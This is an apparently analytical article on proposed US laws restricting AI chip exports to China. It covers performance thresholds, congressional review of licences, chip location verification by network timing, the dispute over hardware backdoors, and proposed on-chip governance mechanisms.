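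The date test is aimed at redesigns like the A800. In August 2025 President Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a Blackwell chip with 30 to 50 per cent less performance. A B300 cut to half its performance would have a TPP of 28,000, which is over the limit, and a weaker version would still be a new chip with a TPP above 4,800.

But the drafts would not ban a new chip like the H20. A chip launched in 2027 with the H20's TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 would meet none of the criteria for a restricted chip, however fast its memory was. Nvidia would need a licence to sell it in China, but officials could grant one. The memory limit determines only whether a chip needs a licence, while the ban on new chips still depends on arithmetic performance.

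### Countries and the exemption for American operators

The drafts name China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Secretary of State can add other countries that were under an American arms embargo at the start of 2026. As in the current BIS rules, the restrictions also apply to a company operating elsewhere if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places.

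The drafts also exempt "trusted" American companies from some licence requirements when they install covered chips abroad and keep control of them. To qualify, a company must keep most of its computing power in the United States, know its customers and submit to yearly checks. Entities based in countries of concern can own no more than a tenth of the company. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* describes this as exporting AI capability as a service. The exemption resembles the AI Diffusion Rule's scheme for approved data-centre operators, but without the caps on each country.

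According to McGuire, the December bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. BIS already imposed this requirement on large rentals in November, so the bill would mainly stop a later official from withdrawing it.

### The length of the ban

The ban on restricted chips has no end date in the drafts, but BIS could not change the definition of a restricted chip until 24 months after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race with China. According to Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news report that he reposted in July, negotiators cut "two years" to 18 months, which probably refers to this freeze on the definition. If the 18 months start when the president signs the bill, and he signs it in December 2026, they end in June 2028, when Trump would still be president.

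The ban would take away the president's power to allow sales of Blackwell chips. It would not stop any current trade, because officials already review applications for these chips under a presumption of denial.

The drafts also had harsher provisions for weaker chips. They would cancel every existing licence for covered chips, including licences for the nearly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May. Until two weeks after Congress received the strategy, officials would have to refuse every new application within one business day. Neither draft set a deadline for the strategy, so an administration that wanted to sell H200s would have good reason to write it quickly. Banks's summary of the July version, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), does not list these provisions, and they may have been dropped.

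### What officials would have to certify

Under both drafts, Commerce must send Congress the application, the proposed licence and several certifications at least 30 days before approving a sale of covered chips. Officials must certify, among other things, that there are "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer has not supported and never will support, even indirectly, a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. If the country practises military-civil fusion, or obliges companies to help its security services, officials must also explain how the licence deals with that.

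An official probably could not honestly sign this for Alibaba, because Chinese military units already ask for systems built on its published models. The drafts keep individual review, but few large Chinese companies could meet the standard they set.

Officials must also certify that the sale will not harm America's lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power. This is the total-capacity argument written into law. A strict reading rules out every sale to China, since each chip narrows the lead a little. Officials would presumably read it less strictly for an order of 50 chips than for one of 75,000.

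Banks's July summary lists milder certifications. A government department would have to certify that exports will not reduce American supply, break existing end-use and end-user controls, or give unauthorised parties remote access. BIS has asked H200 exporters themselves for most of these assurances since January. If the final law uses the milder wording, a great deal will still depend on how far officials believe what they are told.

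### How much power Congress would gain

The House draft lets Congress block a licence by joint resolution. Supporters compare this with arms sales, which Congress has reviewed in a similar way since 1976. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* quotes Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling AI chips "strategic technologies with national security implications, not ordinary exports".

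The arms-sales record suggests that Congress would rarely stop a licence. A joint resolution to block one needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto, and the president's own officials will have proposed the sale. In 2019 both chambers voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. The House draft also gives Congress only 30 days to finish the process, or 60 if Commerce submits the papers between 10 July and 7 September, when members are often away.

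The Senate's April bill leaves out the blocking resolution but keeps the 30-day notice, which may matter more. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the H200 records in November 2026, months after BIS had made its decisions. With advance notice, the committee's staff could have looked into an intermediary with an empty office before BIS approved anything, and members could have objected in public.

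### Limits in statute and limits in agency rules

BIS can rewrite its limits in a day. It used that freedom well in October 2023, when it closed the gap that had allowed sales of the A800 and H800. But the administration has also used it to trade away security rules. It gave up the H20 restriction in 2025 as part of a deal over rare earths, and it suspended the Affiliates Rule during a trade truce. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that senior Senate Democrats held a news conference during the September summit to press the president over his dealings with Xi.

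Only Congress could lift a ban written into law, so a negotiator could not offer to lift it in a deal with China. People who want the ban to last see this as the main attraction of a statute. It is a disadvantage for a president who wants concessions on minerals, because Beijing has less reason to make them.

A statute does not guarantee enforcement. In 2025 Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. He could try the same with chips, but exporters who then sold banned chips would risk prosecution under a later administration. The ban also depends on officials being willing to investigate companies like Megaspeed, and Congress cannot ensure that by setting a TPP limit.

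Making the limit permanent also makes it harder to update. At the pace that Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated, the best American chip would improve by a factor of about 2.1 during an 18-month freeze and 2.6 in 24 months. China's best chips will improve too, and could make the limit pointless before anyone has the power to change it. After the freeze, the drafts would let BIS change the figures only if a committee of several departments agreed and BIS had consulted Congress for 30 days.

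Something similar happened with supercomputers. The defence act of November 1997 gave Congress 180 days to consider each increase in the limit for countries like China and Russia, so the higher military limits of 1999 and early 2000 were to take effect six months after the White House announced them. Ordinary computers kept getting faster in the meantime.

The freeze should do less damage if the controls need tightening. BIS would keep its general powers under the 2018 export control act, so if Nvidia found another gap, BIS could probably still restrict the chip by an ordinary rule. In effect, the bill would set a minimum level of restriction. The 18-month freeze is also short compared with the four years the controls have already lasted.

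### Support, lobbying and Beijing's response

FDD Action, the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, bases most of its case on the shortage of advanced chips. It points out that American companies want more of them than they can get, and argues that these companies should not have to wait behind customers in countries of concern (FDD Action, 2026). This is a better argument for giving American buyers priority than for a ban. Unlike the argument about China's military, it would no longer be persuasive if American demand fell.

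The technology industry opposes all three bills. Nvidia and AMD spent September lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Both companies have a commercial interest, but the drafts do create a problem for anyone planning production. A company could build chips for a licensed order, lose the licence when the law took effect, and not know how long the refusals would last. Nvidia decided in November to stop shipping H200s to China, so this problem is less costly than it would have been in the summer.

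Beijing denounced the measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The complaint fits the Match Act best, because the act would cover sales by foreign equipment makers. It is less convincing about the H200, since Beijing was itself restricting imports of that chip. The Chinese government has also objected specifically to the idea of chips that report their location.

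### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department about six months to require location verification on exported AI chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It would give Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably reveal illegal diversion, as far as is practicable with the techniques then available.

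A mechanism of this kind could be software, firmware (the basic software built into a device), hardware or a physical measure. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that Commerce could choose network-based location checks or settle for periodic audits at the buyer's site. The law might therefore pass without making any chip report its location. In June Representative Bill Huizenga offered the chip security text as another amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which starts with a study of the possible mechanisms.

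Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, also objects to the word "periodic". If owners know when inspectors are coming, they can move chips before or after the visit. The smugglers who allegedly supplied DeepSeek are said to have done almost exactly this. Nuclear inspectors make some of their visits at short notice to prevent this kind of evasion.

### Locating a chip by timing its answer

The best-known way to verify a chip's location, which BIS suggested in the AI Diffusion Rule, is to time a signal between the chip and a trusted server in a known place. The chip needs a secret key. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips already have such keys, which customers use to confirm that a chip is genuine.

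The server generates a random number, signs it and sends it to the chip. The signature proves that the number came from the real server, and because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The chip signs the number with its own key and sends it back. The server checks that signature against the manufacturer's records and measures how long the exchange took.

Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way:

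200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

The chip is therefore within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables seldom run straight and network equipment adds delay. The owner can make the chip look further away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it look closer if the signal travels by cable. A determined cheat could use radio, which travels at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would allow for 1,500 kilometres.

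Whether that is precise enough depends on how far the server is from China. A server in Singapore can check data centres across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. Hainan, China's southern island province, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so even a radio signal would need more than 13 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is therefore not in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. Bangkok is only about 800 kilometres from the Chinese border, so the same answer to a server there would not rule out China. The chip would have to answer within about 5 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 750 kilometres even by radio. In northern Vietnam, which borders China, the server would have to be very close to the chip.

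The time a chip takes to sign its reply can make it seem further away than it is. Each millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the fibre estimate, so a signature that takes 20 milliseconds adds 2,000 kilometres. The cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum described a solution in *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993). The device immediately answers each of a series of very simple challenges, then signs a record of the exchange afterwards, when the delay no longer affects the estimate.

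### Tests and Nvidia's software

Engineers have long located ordinary computers from network delays. *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (Gueye et al., 2006) combined measurements from many known servers and typically came within about 100 kilometres in the United States and 25 in western Europe, but nobody was trying to falsify the results. A smuggler controls the building, the network and the chip's host computer, and there is much less public evidence about how well the method works under those conditions.

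Nvidia has built its own version. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had demonstrated the technology privately, and that it would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips, which have better security features than earlier chips, as part of software that monitors the health of data-centre equipment. Customers would choose whether to install the software.

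The software shows that the basic technique doesn't require a new generation of chips. But as an enforcement tool, a voluntary program has the same weakness as a signed promise, because smugglers won't install it. The government would have to require the software as a condition of sale and treat any chip that stops responding as a possible diversion. Some of those chips would only be broken, in storage or offline for legitimate reasons, so someone would still have to check in person.

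That would be an improvement on sending one officer around South-East Asia. A server can check every chip in a data centre each day, and the officer can visit the places where chips have stopped responding. The replica servers in the New York smuggling case would have failed this check, because a replica has no key. A smuggler could try to extract a real chip's key and put it in a computer near the server, but if every chip has a different key, the smuggler has to repeat the work for each one.

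Timing shows where a chip is, but not who is using it or why. The result for a chip in Johor is the same whether a Malaysian bank or a Chinese laboratory is using it. The method also does little to detect transfers within China. If Alibaba bought licensed H200s and handed them to a military institute 50 kilometres away, the fibre delay would change by half a millisecond, about as much as a change of cable route might cause. Location checks are therefore much better at enforcing a ban across borders than at making licensed sales to China safe.

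### The dispute over backdoors

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, meaning hidden ways to bypass the chip's normal security. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor. The Trump administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again only two weeks earlier.

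Nvidia denied having one. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, addressed as much to Washington as to Beijing. He argued that any hidden control would sooner or later give hackers a way in. As a warning, he cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that let the government recover users' keys. The researcher Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it a year later, and the government eventually abandoned it.

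Reber's argument is strong against a remote off switch. If a single secret could shut down a million chips, every hostile intelligence service would want it, and the victims could include hospitals and power companies. The argument is weaker against a timing check, because a chip that only signs a random number gives nobody control over its work, and the feature need not be secret. Smaller risks remain, since the added code could contain mistakes and the records would show how many chips a company has and roughly where they are.

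Chinese buyers still have a reasonable worry. They cannot fully inspect Nvidia's firmware, and the company can change it with an update. Some American politicians also want chips to do more than report their location. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist, said he was preparing a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Chinese buyers could easily see the location check as a first step toward such controls.

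The suspicion also suits Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In the weeks after the summons, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. The United States loses little from this if it means to refuse the sales anyway. The more serious commercial danger is in countries like Malaysia and Brazil, where Huawei hopes to sell and customers may also dislike hardware that reports to an American server.

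### Stronger limits on the chip

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2024) examines two proposed on-chip mechanisms that would restrict what an owner can do. With "offline licensing", a chip works only for a limited time or amount of computing before it needs a new code from the regulator or manufacturer. With a "fixed set", a chip exchanges data at full speed only with a small group of specified chips, so a buyer could not join thousands of chips into a training cluster.

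| Mechanism | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Location by timing | Show that a chip is within some distance of a server | Nvidia has demonstrated it on current chips |
| Offline licence | Stop or slow a chip whose owner has no valid code | The parts exist, but need protection against tampering |
| Fixed set | Prevent large clusters | Needs changes to chip and network design |
| Training records | Let an inspector check how a developer made a model | Research stage |
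| Sealed rule-checking processor | Enforce agreed rules on each job | Early design and prototypes |

Tampering is the main difficulty for everything below the first row. The owner has the chip for years, and a state can afford laboratories that open it and probe its circuits. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a chip and a separate checking processor in a sealed enclosure that disables them if someone breaks in. Even if the enclosure works, it would take years to design, test and manufacture at scale, and it would do nothing about the chips already in use.

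An offline licence would make a sale more like a rental. If the exporting state found out that a buyer had broken its promise, it could refuse the next code, which it cannot do with an H200 today.

### Whether a chip could verify its own use

Nvidia once tried to restrict one use of its cards directly. In 2021, when people were buying gaming cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, it sold cards that detected the mining calculation and ran it at half speed. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally removed the limit on one model by releasing a test version of its driver. By May 2022, the mining company NiceHash had software that removed the limit on most of the cards.

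Mining was also easy to detect, because Ethereum used one published calculation and everyone who ran it was mining. Military and civilian AI models use the same arithmetic, so a chip can't detect military use in the same way.

Inspectors could still verify some promises with better records. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later give an inspector the training data and a record of the process, and the inspector would rerun small parts of the training to confirm that they produce the saved fingerprints. The inspector could then check a promise not to train a model above a certain size, or to use only the data declared. But the inspector would need access to material that companies guard closely, and chips without the feature would leave no record.

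A technical lock is more promising for the hospital in Shanghai, which needs to run only one program that reads scans. The chip could refuse any program without an approved signature, much as a games console refuses unlicensed games. If the lock held, officials could rely on the chip instead of the hospital's word. Alibaba could not accept the same lock, because its engineers write new programs every day and it rents computing to customers who do the same. For a buyer like Alibaba, a chip might one day verify how many other chips it is connected to, or how large a model it trains, but officials would still have to take the buyer's word on whether the chip was used for translation or targeting.

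A chip that could verify that promise would still not satisfy someone who accepts the total-capacity argument, but one that could only be used to read X-rays might.
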